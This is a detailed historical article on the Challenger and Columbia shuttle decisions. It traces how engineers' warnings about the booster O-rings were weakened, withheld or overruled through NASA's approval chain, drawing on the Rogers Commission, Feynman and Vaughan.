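# Overruled engineering dissent in the Challenger and Columbia shuttle decisions

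## How a shuttle flight was approved and who could stop it

The Space Shuttle was NASA's crewed, partly reusable spacecraft, which first flew to orbit in April 1981. NASA lost two shuttles in flight, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and seven astronauts died each time. Before each loss, engineers had raised a concern about the part that failed.

Challenger lifted off from Florida on the morning of January 28, 1986, after a night well below freezing, and broke up during the climb. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters, past the rubber O-rings that sealed it. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold, according to *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, a chapter of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Their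 managers reversed the advice that night.

Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the accident began 81.7 seconds into the flight, when a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and, 0.2 seconds later, hit the front edge of the left wing. Ground teams first noticed the strike the next day, when they reviewed the launch films. Some NASA engineers then tried to get images of the wing in orbit but failed. On February 1, as Columbia came back through the atmosphere, superheated air entered the hole left by the foam and melted the wing's aluminum structure from inside. The spacecraft broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing.

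President Reagan created the first investigating body by executive order on February 3, 1986, and chose members with no connection to the mission. It is usually called the Rogers Commission, after its chairman, William Rogers. Reagan asked the members to establish the probable cause of the accident and recommend corrective action. The *Report to the President* (1986), delivered that June, covered some wider safety matters but not budgets or the rest of the shuttle program.

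NASA set up the Columbia Accident Investigation Board within two hours of losing the shuttle's signal, under procedures written after Challenger. The board's 13 members decided early on to examine NASA's history, budgets and culture as well as the damaged wing. Their August 2003 report gave those organizational causes as much weight as the foam that struck the wing.

### The vehicle and the organizations behind it

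The orbiter, about the size of a small airliner, carried the crew and cargo and landed like an airplane. Panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite, protected the front edges of its wings, which met air at 2,800 to 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit on the way down. The external tank, 154 feet long, held liquid hydrogen and oxygen for the orbiter's three main engines and was covered with about an inch of insulating foam. Workers shaped some of the foam by hand around the bipod, where the orbiter's forward struts met the tank, and the piece that hit Columbia came from there. Each tank flew once and burned up. Two solid rocket boosters, attached to the tank, provided 85 percent of the thrust for the first two minutes and then parachuted into the sea for reuse.

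The boosters came from Utah in segments, which crews in Florida stacked. Each joint they made, called a field joint, had a primary O-ring to hold back the burning gas and a secondary O-ring behind it in case the primary failed.

NASA bought each part from a contractor and put one of its field centers in charge of that contractor. Rockwell International built the orbiter under the Johnson Space Center in Houston. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, managed the other three contracts: Martin Marietta's for the tank, Morton Thiokol's for the boosters and Rocketdyne's for the main engines. The Kennedy Space Center in Florida assembled, checked and launched the shuttle. By 2003 mergers had changed most of the company names, and United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, ran the shuttle's daily operations. Marshall still managed the contracts for the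 tank and the booster motors.

### From the contractor to headquarters

NASA numbered its levels of shuttle management from the top down. Level I was headquarters in Washington, Level II was the program office at Johnson, Level III was the project offices at the centers, and Level IV was the contractors. The Flight Readiness Review started with the contractors and moved up to headquarters.

Approval of a shuttle flight began when each contractor certified in writing that its hardware was ready to fly and gave the certificate to the responsible Level III project manager. At Marshall, the project managers also presented their case to the center director. The center director at Kennedy chaired the review of the launch facilities. Each element of the shuttle program then certified to the Level II program manager that it had finished manufacture, assembly, test and checkout. About two weeks before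 launch, the Associate Administrator for Space Flight, the Level I official, chaired a final conference with the program manager, NASA's chief engineer, the center directors, the project managers and senior people from the contractors.

The approval sequence for Challenger's last flight took about six weeks. Jesse Moore, the Associate Administrator, set the dates on December 13, 1985. Joseph Kilminster signed for Thiokol's boosters on January 9, and Moore's review took place on January 15. On January 23, Moore declared the mission ready to fly, provided that the remaining open work was completed.

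The Mission Management Team was responsible for a flight from 48 hours before launch until the crew had left the landed orbiter. Its managers supported the Associate Administrator and the program manager and stayed on call throughout. The team met formally one day before launch to close open items, discuss new or continuing anomalies and hear the weather forecast. NASA encouraged people to report anything new that had come up since the readiness review. The foam hit Columbia after liftoff, too late for any readiness review, so anyone worried about it had to persuade this team while the shuttle was in orbit.

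### Ratings, waivers, constraints and anomalies

Much of what went up this chain depended on how people at lower levels had classified it. NASA rated every component by the consequences of its failure, assuming the worst conditions. The Commission's chapter *The Silent Safety Program* lists the ratings. Failure of a Criticality 1 part meant loss of the crew or the vehicle, failure of a Criticality 2 part meant loss of the mission, and Criticality 3 covered everything else. The letter R, for redundant, marked parts with a backup, so failure of a 1R part meant loss of the crew or the vehicle only if the backup failed too.

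Under a 1977 program requirement, most subsystems had to be at least fail-safe, meaning that they could suffer one failure and the mission could still end successfully. The requirement exempted the primary structure, pressure vessels and the thermal protection system, which the foam breached on Columbia. A Criticality 1 part did not meet the requirement, so it could fly only with a waiver, which is formal permission to fly without meeting a requirement. Marshall changed the booster field joint's rating from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1, which meant that the secondary O-ring no longer officially counted as a backup. Levels I and II then approved a waiver for the joint in March 1983.

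A launch constraint was supposed to be a stronger barrier. It arose from a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching. *An Accident Rooted in History*, another chapter of the Commission's report, describes Marshall's written rule of 1980. Under that rule, every open problem on a part rated 1, 1R, 2 or 2R was a constraint until engineers had resolved it or had sufficient grounds to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, gave the Commission a looser definition. He said a constraint meant that the project had to present its latest observations at the readiness review and show that they were within the range already seen in earlier flights and tests.

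Under the written rule, a recurring problem keeps the shuttle on the ground, but under Mulloy's test it becomes part of the case for flying if it recurs in a familiar form.

Mulloy could also lift a constraint he had imposed himself. He placed one on the boosters in July 1985 because of O-ring damage and waived it for six consecutive shuttle flights before Challenger's last. NASA's problem-reporting rules required project offices to tell Level II about any constraint. Marshall did not report this one, and neither Moore nor Arnold Aldrich, the Level II program manager, knew about it.

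Labeling an unexpected event during a mission an "in-flight anomaly" was another way to report it to higher management. Once a project had logged an anomaly, it had to submit the problem through Level II for a formal closeout, which meant resolving it or showing that it did not threaten the next flight. But the project decided what to log. When Aldrich reviewed the files after the accident, he found that the booster project had not classed erosion, the burning away of O-rings by hot gas, as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports on it had passed from one flight to the next.

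Ordinary problem reports might have filled the gap, since Level III once had to send Level II all reports on flight-critical hardware. In March 1983 Level II limited that requirement to hardware shared by several elements and the interfaces between elements. Johnson's director of safety, reliability and quality assurance had proposed the change, and later explained it as streamlining for a shuttle that had finished its test flights. During 1984 and 1985 Marshall sent none of its monthly problem lists to Level II management.

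### Who could say no

The power to stop a launch followed from the signatures, because each level acted on a certificate from the level below.

| Level | Who held it in January 1986 | How they could stop a launch |
|---|---|---|
| IV, contractor | Joseph Kilminster for Thiokol's boosters; Rockwell's managers for the orbiter | Refuse to certify the hardware, or recommend against launch afterwards |
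| III, project | Lawrence Mulloy for the boosters; above him Stanley Reinartz, head of Marshall's shuttle projects | Refuse to endorse the certificate, or keep a launch constraint in force |
| II, program | Arnold Aldrich at Johnson | Refuse the program's certification, or hold the launch as leader of the Mission Management Team |
| I, headquarters | Jesse Moore, Associate Administrator for Space Flight | Withhold approval at the final review or during the countdown |

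Gene Thomas, the launch director at Kennedy, worked alongside this chain, using the launch commit criteria, a list of limits for the countdown. Some of the limits were only advisory, and none covered the temperature of the booster joints. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, was senior to both Mulloy and Reinartz at their center but had no place in the chain. Reinartz reported to Aldrich on shuttle matters, and Lucas testified that he himself had never reported to Aldrich. NASA's safety staff were also outside the chain, and the Mission Management Team had no safety representative during Challenger's countdown.

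In practice, a contractor's flat refusal seems to have been enough to stop a flight. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, thought Thiokol's case against the Challenger launch was weak, but said he would not recommend launching over the company's objection. Earlier that evening, Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, had told Reinartz that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted. Hardy and Lovingood were questioned after a fatal accident and had every reason to remember their own caution, but Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who fought hardest against the launch, remembered Hardy's remark the same way.

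However, the refusal had to come from Thiokol as a company. When Mulloy wanted Thiokol's position, he asked Kilminster, who signed all of its flight readiness documents. The engineers who had studied the joint signed none of them, and could stop a launch only by persuading the managers who did.

### Three ways an objection can fail

A decision-maker may hear an objection and still overrule it, as Thiokol's managers did when they recommended the launch after their engineers argued against it. This is not irregular in itself. Boisjoly told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and decide otherwise. If something is wrong with such a decision, the fault lies in who has the power to make it or in what the objectors have to prove.

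Other objections never reach the person who decides. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers' objection to the launch, and Levels I and II never received it. Aldrich, Moore, Thomas and the director of Kennedy all testified that they had not known of it before the launch. Mulloy defended keeping it at Level III on the grounds that no launch commit criterion had been broken, no waiver was needed in his judgment, and project offices settled many problems that Aldrich and Moore never heard about. His last point is fair, since a program manager could not have handled every technical dispute. But this practice let the people who had just settled the dispute in favor of flying decide what was worth passing on. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the officials above them would have launched had they known all the facts.

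People who believe a flight is unsafe sometimes never formally object. On the morning of the Challenger launch, ice covered much of the tower beside the shuttle, and Rockwell's engineers could not predict where the ice would fly when the engines lit. Rocco Petrone, who ran the company's shuttle division from California, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe. One of them, Robert Glaysher, said by his own account at the nine o'clock meeting of the Mission Management Team that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this to mean that Rockwell would not give an unqualified go, but was neither asking nor insisting that he stop the launch. NASA's director of shuttle engineering at Kennedy said that it had not sounded like Rockwell's usual "no-go", and Rockwell's vice president of engineering agreed that he had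 never used those words.

The ice did not cause the accident, and the Commission found Rockwell's position too ambiguous to count as a recommendation against launch. It still criticized NASA because managers appeared to want Rockwell to prove that launching was unsafe, when the burden of proof should have rested on those who said it was safe.

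## O-ring erosion before Challenger, 1977 to 1985

In 1973 NASA chose Thiokol to build the shuttle's boosters, mainly because of cost. The selection board ranked the company fourth of four on design and development, but the selection officials thought its technical weaknesses would be easy to correct, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Thiokol based its design on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. Each Titan joint had one O-ring. Thiokol added a second, which the selection officials praised as an innovation that would make the joint more reliable.

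### How the field joint worked

The rim of one booster segment (the tang) slid into a U-shaped channel in the rim of the next (the clevis), and 177 steel pins locked them together. The two O-rings sat in grooves inside the joint. Assembly crews packed putty between the rings and the burning fuel to shield the rings from the heat.

The joint relied on the motor's pressure to seal it. At ignition, hot gas would push the putty outward, the putty would compress the air in front of it, and the air would force the primary O-ring into the narrow gap between tang and clevis. If the primary ring did not seal, the secondary ring would move into the gap behind it in the same way. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the O-rings.

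In 1977 Thiokol tested the strength of a steel case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The joint between the case segments opened under pressure, although the company had calculated that it would close. The thin walls of the segments bulged more than the thick joint, so the tang and the inner leg of the clevis tilted apart, a movement engineers called joint rotation. This opened the gap at the primary O-ring by as much as 0.052 inch.

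Joint rotation affected the secondary O-ring, the backup, most. Once a motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure, the gap in the joint could be wide enough for the secondary ring to lose contact with the metal. In August 1985 Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, told Marshall that the secondary ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, that its chances of sealing fell between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and that they were slight from 330 to 600 milliseconds.

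Cold made this worse because a squeezed ring has to spring back to follow the metal as the gap opens, and cold rubber springs back slowly. In early 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between two plates and then moved the plates apart about as far and as fast as the joint would open. At 100 degrees Fahrenheit the ring stayed in contact. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had still not touched the plate again after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. These times are very long for a joint that had to seal in well under a second, though they are not predictions for a flight, because gas pressure would also push on the ring in a real booster.

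The putty was also a problem because air or gas could bore a narrow hole through it, which then directed a jet of hot gas at one spot on the primary ring. A U.S. House committee that investigated the accident noted that engineers had often found erosion lined up with these holes. The jet ate a pit in the ring if it had already sealed. If the ring had not yet sealed, gas rushed past and burned its edge, removing rubber much faster. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly described this as a race between the ring sealing and burning away.

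### Marshall's engineers object

Thiokol did not accept that the 1977 test proved joint rotation would cause serious trouble, and it scheduled no further tests. Engineers at Marshall disagreed. In October 1977 Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design alone was unacceptable and recommended a new tang and tighter tolerances on the clevis. He then drafted two memos that John Miller, the head of Marshall's solid rocket motor branch, signed. In the first, from January 1978, they warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure" unless Thiokol tightened the joint with shims, thin strips of metal. In the second, a year later, they called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" and pointed out that the secondary ring could completely separate from its sealing surface.

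Both memos went to Glenn Eudy, Marshall's chief engineer for the motor. George Hardy, who then managed the booster project, received a copy of the second. The Commission found no reply from Eudy, and Thiokol apparently never saw either memo. In February 1979 Ray and Eudy visited an O-ring manufacturer, whose staff said the gap was larger than any they had experience with and suggested a different type of seal. The project instead used larger O-rings and thicker shims.

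In 1980 a committee reviewing the shuttle's fitness to fly asked for full-scale firings with propellant at 40 to 90 degrees, and for a burst test with one O-ring removed. Program officials replied that existing and planned tests were enough, and the committee accepted the motor that September. In November NASA rated the joint Criticality 1R, the rating for a part with a backup. The same entry on the critical items list included a warning that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed after the motor passed 40 percent of its maximum pressure.

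### First damage, and a limit to fit it

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring in the right booster to a depth of 0.053 inch. NASA never found deeper erosion of a primary O-ring in any field joint it recovered. Nobody reported the erosion at the headquarters readiness review for the next flight, and Marshall did not assign it a number in its problem-tracking system. Thiokol suspected that holes in the putty had caused the erosion and began testing how crews applied the putty.

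In 1982 high-pressure tests and tests of a new lightweight case persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray was right about the secondary ring, and on December 17 they changed the joint's rating from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1. They now had to justify relying on a single ring in flight. Howard McIntosh of Thiokol cited the Titan's success with one O-ring, the leak checks, the burst test and the ground firings. But he also cited a test in which the joint had moved only 0.030 inch, too little to unseat the secondary ring, and he later said he had hoped this would be enough to restore the 1R rating.

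Most of the managers seem to have kept trusting the secondary O-ring as a backup. Hardy, Lawrence Mulloy and Judson Lovingood all thought it would work unless several parts at the extremes of their tolerances were combined in one joint, as did Glynn Lunney, the program manager who handled the waiver in March 1983. Neither the critical items list nor the waiver mentioned this exception. Michael Weeks, who approved the waiver at headquarters, said that people in the program considered the booster one of the parts they worried about least.

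Damage became frequent with the tenth flight, 41-B, in February 1984, when one ring eroded in a field joint and another in a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. It calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inch, and a ring with 0.095 inch cut away had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch in the laboratory. Based on those figures, Marshall recorded that no remedy was needed and that the problem did not constrain later launches. Headquarters approved the next flight on March 30, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

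Keith Coates, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that Thiokol had not justified its confidence in eroded rings. Miller warned that both rings could burn if the putty failed. Headquarters asked for a formal review of the joint by the end of May 1984. Thiokol sent a plan that month and its final answer 15 months later.

After stacking the segments, crews checked for leaks by pumping air between the two O-rings. At low pressure the putty could hold the air in and hide a bad primary ring, so NASA raised the pressure in steps, to 200 pounds per square inch for field joints from 41-B onward. But the higher pressure made more holes in the putty. The Commission found one damaged field joint in the nine flights before the change. It wrote that more than half of the later missions had such damage, although its flight-by-flight list shows it on only six of fifteen, one of which had only signs of heat. As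 the pressure rose, the share of flights with nozzle joint damage went from 12 percent to 56 percent and then 88 percent. Thiokol and NASA both knew that the check could cause erosion, but they kept it because they thought an undetected bad seal was worse.

### Cold in January 1985, and a ring that never sealed

Flight 51-C launched on January 24, 1985, with its O-rings at 53 degrees, the coldest launch until then. Four joints were damaged, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Boisjoly found jet-black grease between the rings along more than 100 degrees of arc. He considered this blow-by far more serious than any earlier one because hot gas had passed the primary ring of a field joint.

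On January 31 Mulloy ordered the next readiness review to cover every case of O-ring erosion and the reasons for accepting it. Thiokol's presentation on February 8 was its most detailed so far, and the first at a flight readiness assessment to mention temperature. The company concluded that cold had made blow-by more likely, that the next flight could behave the same way, and that this was "not desirable but is acceptable". Mulloy took an 18-page version to the next level at Marshall. By the headquarters review on February 21, it had been cut to one chart that didn't mention temperature. The reasons for accepting the risk were the short exposure to hot gas and redundancy, although Marshall had officially ruled more than two years earlier that the joint had no reliable redundancy.

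Flight 51-B flew on April 29, and Thiokol opened its left nozzle joint in Utah on June 25. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inch, almost twice the calculated maximum of 0.090, which Thiokol had since revised down to 0.070. The ring had apparently never sealed, and Mulloy later explained that the model covered only rings that did. The secondary ring had lost 0.032 inch but held. The joint had been leak-checked at 100 pounds per square inch, and Mulloy and his colleagues concluded that at this pressure the putty had hidden a ring that could not seal. They raised the pressure to 200 and presented this as the fix at the headquarters review on July 2. Nobody there mentioned how far the erosion had exceeded the prediction.

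Mulloy imposed the July launch constraint because of this nozzle joint, and waived it for the six flights before Challenger's last. He did not impose one for the field joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked him why not, since a failed prediction for the nozzle joint should have cast doubt on the one for the field joints. Mulloy answered that the primary rings in the field joints had eroded but had always sealed.

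On December 10, 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to mark its O-ring problems closed, although the work to fix them was unfinished. Russell said he drafted the request "because I was asked to do it", and that he understood Marshall's director of engineering wanted old items off the list. Mulloy and his colleague Lawrence Wear testified that they had refused. But staff at Marshall marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986, which Mulloy called an error. As a result, it did not come up as an open constraint in the reviews for Challenger.

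### Boisjoly's memo of July 31

Five weeks after Thiokol opened the nozzle joint, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering. He said the company's "mistakenly accepted" position had been to fly without fear of failure while it worked toward a solution, and that the nozzle damage had changed this. If the same thing happened in a field joint, he wrote, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, because the secondary ring could not keep up with the opening gap. He said a failure would result in loss of human life. The Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials* include the full memo.

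In the memo, Boisjoly asked for a full-time team with formal authority and the field joint as its first priority. Thiokol had formed an unofficial team on July 19, but he called it "essentially nonexistent." His manager, Jack Kapp, countersigned the memo. Boisjoly did not ask Thiokol to stop flights in the meantime.

On August 19 Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on the whole history of the seals. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but advised that it was safe to keep flying if the joints were clean, passed the 200-pound leak check, and compressed their O-rings enough. The Commission later judged that the briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

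Lund set up an official task force the next day, and by the end of August Thiokol had 43 possible designs for the field joint. Arnold Thompson, a structures supervisor, proposed a quicker fix using the thickest possible shims and slightly fatter O-rings, which would nearly double the squeeze. He later testified that the fatter rings would not fit the joints sealed at the factory and that some people worried about mixing up two nearly identical sizes. In October Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the task force. Boisjoly wrote that month that even NASA could see management was blocking the work.

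### Feynman on safety margins and failure odds

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, attacked the arithmetic behind these decisions in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Erosion on 51-C had reached a third of the ring's radius, and rings in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the O-rings to a bridge built to carry three times its expected load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Thiokol had designed the O-rings not to erode, so any erosion meant that the design had failed and that nobody knew how far the failure could go.

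The project sometimes relied on margins much smaller than a factor of three. Mulloy told the Commission that a ring could lose 0.125 inch and still seal, against a worst case of 0.053 inch in a field joint, which is a factor of about two and a half. A Commission staff member pointed out that the earlier readiness reviews had compared a predicted loss of 0.090 inch with a proven tolerance of 0.095 inch, a margin of about 5 percent. The prediction came partly from a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and according to Feynman some of the data points lay at twice the value on the curve, a difference far larger than the 5 percent margin.

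He also objected to treating past success as proof of safety, and compared it to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. Even if a shuttle had a 1 in 100 chance of being lost on each flight, NASA would still have a 79 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. The 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident therefore could not show that the risk was small, and the damaged rings were evidence that it might not be.

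NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Feynman wrote that, at management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid rockets, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for early design errors, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets and that 1 in 100 might be achievable. Officials replied that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", which Feynman thought could mean either that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

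Engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers. Marshall's engineers put the chance of failure for the shuttle's main engines at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put it at 1 in 10,000, and management again claimed 1 in 100,000. Feynman could not decide what lay behind such figures. He wrote in one place that officials had fooled themselves, and in another that management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "for whatever purpose", whether for use inside NASA or outside it.

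### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan wanted a case of an organization breaking rules, and the Commission's account seemed to offer one, in which managers under schedule pressure took a known risk and hid it. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts how she checked the three most controversial apparent violations against NASA's procedures and found that all three actions had complied with them. She dropped her initial assumption of misconduct and reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using NASA's files, the Commission's hearings, transcripts of 160 interviews by investigators, and her own conversations with participants.

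Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a cycle that the booster engineers and managers repeated. They saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, and officially accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. Each time, they compared the new damage with what they had accepted the last time, so the standard loosened. In 1977 the standard was a joint that closed under pressure and O-rings that hot gas never touched. By late 1985 it allowed erosion and blow-by within the range of earlier flights. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and she thought the people involved did not notice how far the standard had shifted.

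*NASA Cultures* (2006) argues that the warnings were easy to misread. Some were mixed, because clean flights followed damaged ones. After 41-D in August 1984, two flights came back with no O-ring damage. Others looked weak because they seemed unlikely to recur. Thiokol linked the damage on 51-C, for example, to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually the warnings became routine. Eight of the nine flights in 1985 returned with some sign of heat or erosion on an O-ring, and damage on that scale began to look like normal booster behavior.

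Two wider conditions kept the cycle going. NASA had promised more flights than its budget could easily support, and Vaughan argues that this turned its engineering culture into a "culture of production" that valued schedule, efficiency and following procedure. NASA stopped flights for clear threats to the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but gave less time and money to ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. The second condition is what Vaughan calls "structural secrecy", in which the way NASA divided its work hid the seriousness of the O-ring problem from people who could have intervened. Top officials depended on the booster project for both the data and its interpretation. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told the Commission that he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 if he had known the joint lacked a backup.

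In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), Vaughan recalls that the engineers' repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. The magazine wrongly gives the putty as its example of a fix. Thiokol had used putty in the joint from the start and suspected it of causing the erosion. The higher leak-check pressure is a better example.

### Normalization or reasonable learning?

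Engineers also notice, study and accept harmless flaws and then fly, so the cycle alone does not show whether a decision was good or bad. Every shuttle mission returned with anomalies on many parts, and NASA could not have flown at all if it had stopped the program for each one. Reasonable learning would have required a limit set in advance, a cause the engineers understood, and a willingness to stop when the evidence went against them.

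The project had a limit from 1984, and 51-B exceeded it. Mulloy's team had a plausible and testable explanation, which was that the joint had passed only a weak leak check. If a check at 200 pounds guaranteed that a ring sealed, gas should no longer have got past the primary rings in the nozzle joints. The Commission's flight list shows that it did on 51-G in June 1985 and 61-B in November, both after checks at 200 pounds. The field joints on 61-A also let gas past in October, and nobody raised that flight's damage at the headquarters review for the next one. By then, damage within the range of earlier flights was no longer considered noteworthy.

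Ray and Thiokol had disagreed since 1977 about how far the joint opened. In August 1985 they agreed to devise a "referee test", but it was still unfinished at the time of Challenger's last flight. This unresolved disagreement is the best evidence against calling the process learning, because the value of the backup ring depended on how far the joint opened, and NASA flew 24 times without knowing.

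This history does not mean that the managers knowingly gambled. Even Boisjoly, the sharpest critic inside Thiokol, described the earlier position as a mistaken belief that it was safe to fly. Mulloy asked for the full erosion history, imposed the constraint himself and, by his own account, refused to let it lapse. Someone hiding a risk he understood would be unlikely to do these things. Mulloy's testimony came after the accident and served his interests, but neither is true of his January 1985 message.

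Vaughan's account is weaker for the last six months of 1985. Secrecy cannot fully explain why headquarters let flights continue, because a headquarters engineer was in Utah when Thiokol opened the 51-B joint, Weeks received a memo about it three days later, and the August briefing covered the whole history. Headquarters did not, however, receive a recommendation to stop flying.

In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow objected more broadly that Vaughan had substituted culture for power, and that managers had simply used their authority over engineers. Boisjoly also blamed conduct more than culture. In a résumé that the Online Ethics Center reproduces, he wrote of "organizational misbehavior" at both Thiokol and NASA. Both men were thinking mainly of the night before the launch, but the objection also fits late 1985. By then some of the engineers who worked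 most closely on the joint no longer accepted its condition as normal, yet they had no power to stop a flight. Ebeling told other members of the task force that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, but he later told the Commission that he had "unfortunately" not raised this concern with "the right people."

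## The Thiokol teleconference of 27 January 1986

NASA first tried to launch Challenger on January 27 but called off the attempt at 12:36 p.m. because of high crosswinds. Managers then asked every contractor whether anything stood in the way of launching at 9:38 the next morning. The dispute began at about one o'clock with a more specific question from Lawrence Wear, who ran the booster motor project at NASA's Marshall center under Mulloy. He asked Boyd Brinton, a Thiokol manager, whether the company was worried about the predicted cold and what it had said about cold after flight 51-C a year earlier. Brinton then telephoned Thiokol in Utah.

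Most of what is known about the next 22 hours comes from memory and a few people's notes. Mulloy told the Commission on February 14 that, as far as he knew, nobody had recorded the main call. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) questioned Thiokol's people under oath on February 25, and Mulloy and Hardy the next day. By then some of these witnesses had read about their own remarks in the newspapers.

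### An afternoon of telephone calls

The Mission Management Team met at 2 p.m., when the forecast was for about 11 hours in the low twenties Fahrenheit. Its members discussed frozen drains, safety showers and water trays on the launch pad. Mulloy considered the temperature of the boosters' recovery batteries and steering fuel units, and reported no constraint from the boosters. The team decided to go ahead and asked everyone to call if the cold caused trouble later.

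At 2:30 Ebeling gathered Boisjoly, Thompson, Russell and other engineers in Utah. They had heard that the temperature might fall to 18 degrees. Ebeling recalled that after an hour they were adamant about their concern, because the joints would be far colder than on any earlier flight and far colder than Thiokol had qualified them for.

Around four o'clock Ebeling called Allan McDonald, who directed the booster motor project at Thiokol and was the company's senior representative at Kennedy for this launch. McDonald obtained a newer forecast of 22 degrees overnight and 26 at launch time. He told Ebeling to involve Lund, the vice president of engineering, and to have the engineers recommend a specific launch temperature with reasons. He wanted "an engineering decision, not a program management decision." McDonald could not reach Mulloy at his motel, so he asked Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident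 manager at Kennedy, to arrange a conference call.

The first call, at 5:45, linked Thiokol with Reinartz, Lovingood, Hardy and others. According to the Commission's chronology, Thiokol thought NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon. Lovingood understood this as advice to delay. Reinartz, his superior, thought Thiokol was only raising questions for the right people to examine.

Lovingood wanted two senior Marshall officials on the next call: Lucas, the center's director, and James Kingsbury, Hardy's boss. He also wanted to take the matter to Levels II and I if Thiokol advised against launching. At 6:30 he telephoned Reinartz and suggested alerting Aldrich. At 7:00 Reinartz and Mulloy went to Lucas's motel room and told him and Kingsbury about the concern and the coming call. Lucas asked them to keep him informed. Reinartz did not recall mentioning Lovingood's suggestions, and he accepted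 before the Commission that the decision not to take the matter to Level II had been his.

### Thiokol says no

The main call was due to start at 8:15 but began at 8:45 because Thiokol's charts arrived late by fax. About 30 people took part from Utah, Huntsville and Kennedy, none of them from NASA's safety organization. The engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and many were handwritten. The pages with Thiokol's conclusions arrived last, so at first participants at Marshall and Kennedy discussed the data without knowing what the company would recommend.

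Thiokol argued that cold could make the primary O-ring seal too late. The leak check pushed the ring to the wrong side of its groove, so at ignition it had to move across the groove and squeeze into the gap. In the cold the rubber would be harder and the grease around it thicker. Boisjoly compared this to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the ring sealed late, hot gas would blow past it for longer, and by then the joint might have opened too far for the secondary ring to seal it. Boisjoly had been comfortable flying because the secondary ring was likely to seal during the first 170 milliseconds. He now feared that the cold would delay sealing beyond that period.

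His main evidence was the coal-black grease he had found between the rings after flight 51-C, over 80 degrees of arc in one booster and 110 in the other. The estimated temperature of Challenger's O-rings the next morning was 29°F. Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch until the O-rings reached 53°F, their temperature on 51-C and the lowest of any earlier flight.

Someone on the line asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't and knew only that the cold was taking the joint "away from goodness." Someone else pointed out that blow-by had also occurred on flight 61-A, at 75 degrees. Boisjoly replied that there had been much more of it on 51-C. He and Thompson had been trying since October to get more test data on cold O-rings, but the testing machine kept breaking down and other work had priority.

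### What Mulloy and Hardy said

Mulloy asked Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the boosters, for his recommendation, and Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against his engineers' advice. Mulloy then said that, as he read the data, nothing Thiokol had presented changed NASA's reasons for accepting the joint in 1982. He explained to the Commission on February 26 that if the primary ring failed to seat, the secondary ring would take the pressure before the joint opened significantly. Reinartz added that he thought the motor was qualified from 40 to 90 degrees, which was inconsistent with a limit of 53 degrees.

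Reinartz asked for Hardy's opinion, and Hardy used the word "appalled." Hardy testified that he had said "somewhat appalled" and was referring to Thiokol's interpretation of some of the data. McDonald, Boisjoly, Lund and Mason all remembered him as appalled by the recommendation itself. All four worked for Thiokol, but Mason and Lund had ended up on the opposite side of the argument from Boisjoly, so their agreement is some evidence for that version. Lund said the remark made him wonder what he had missed.

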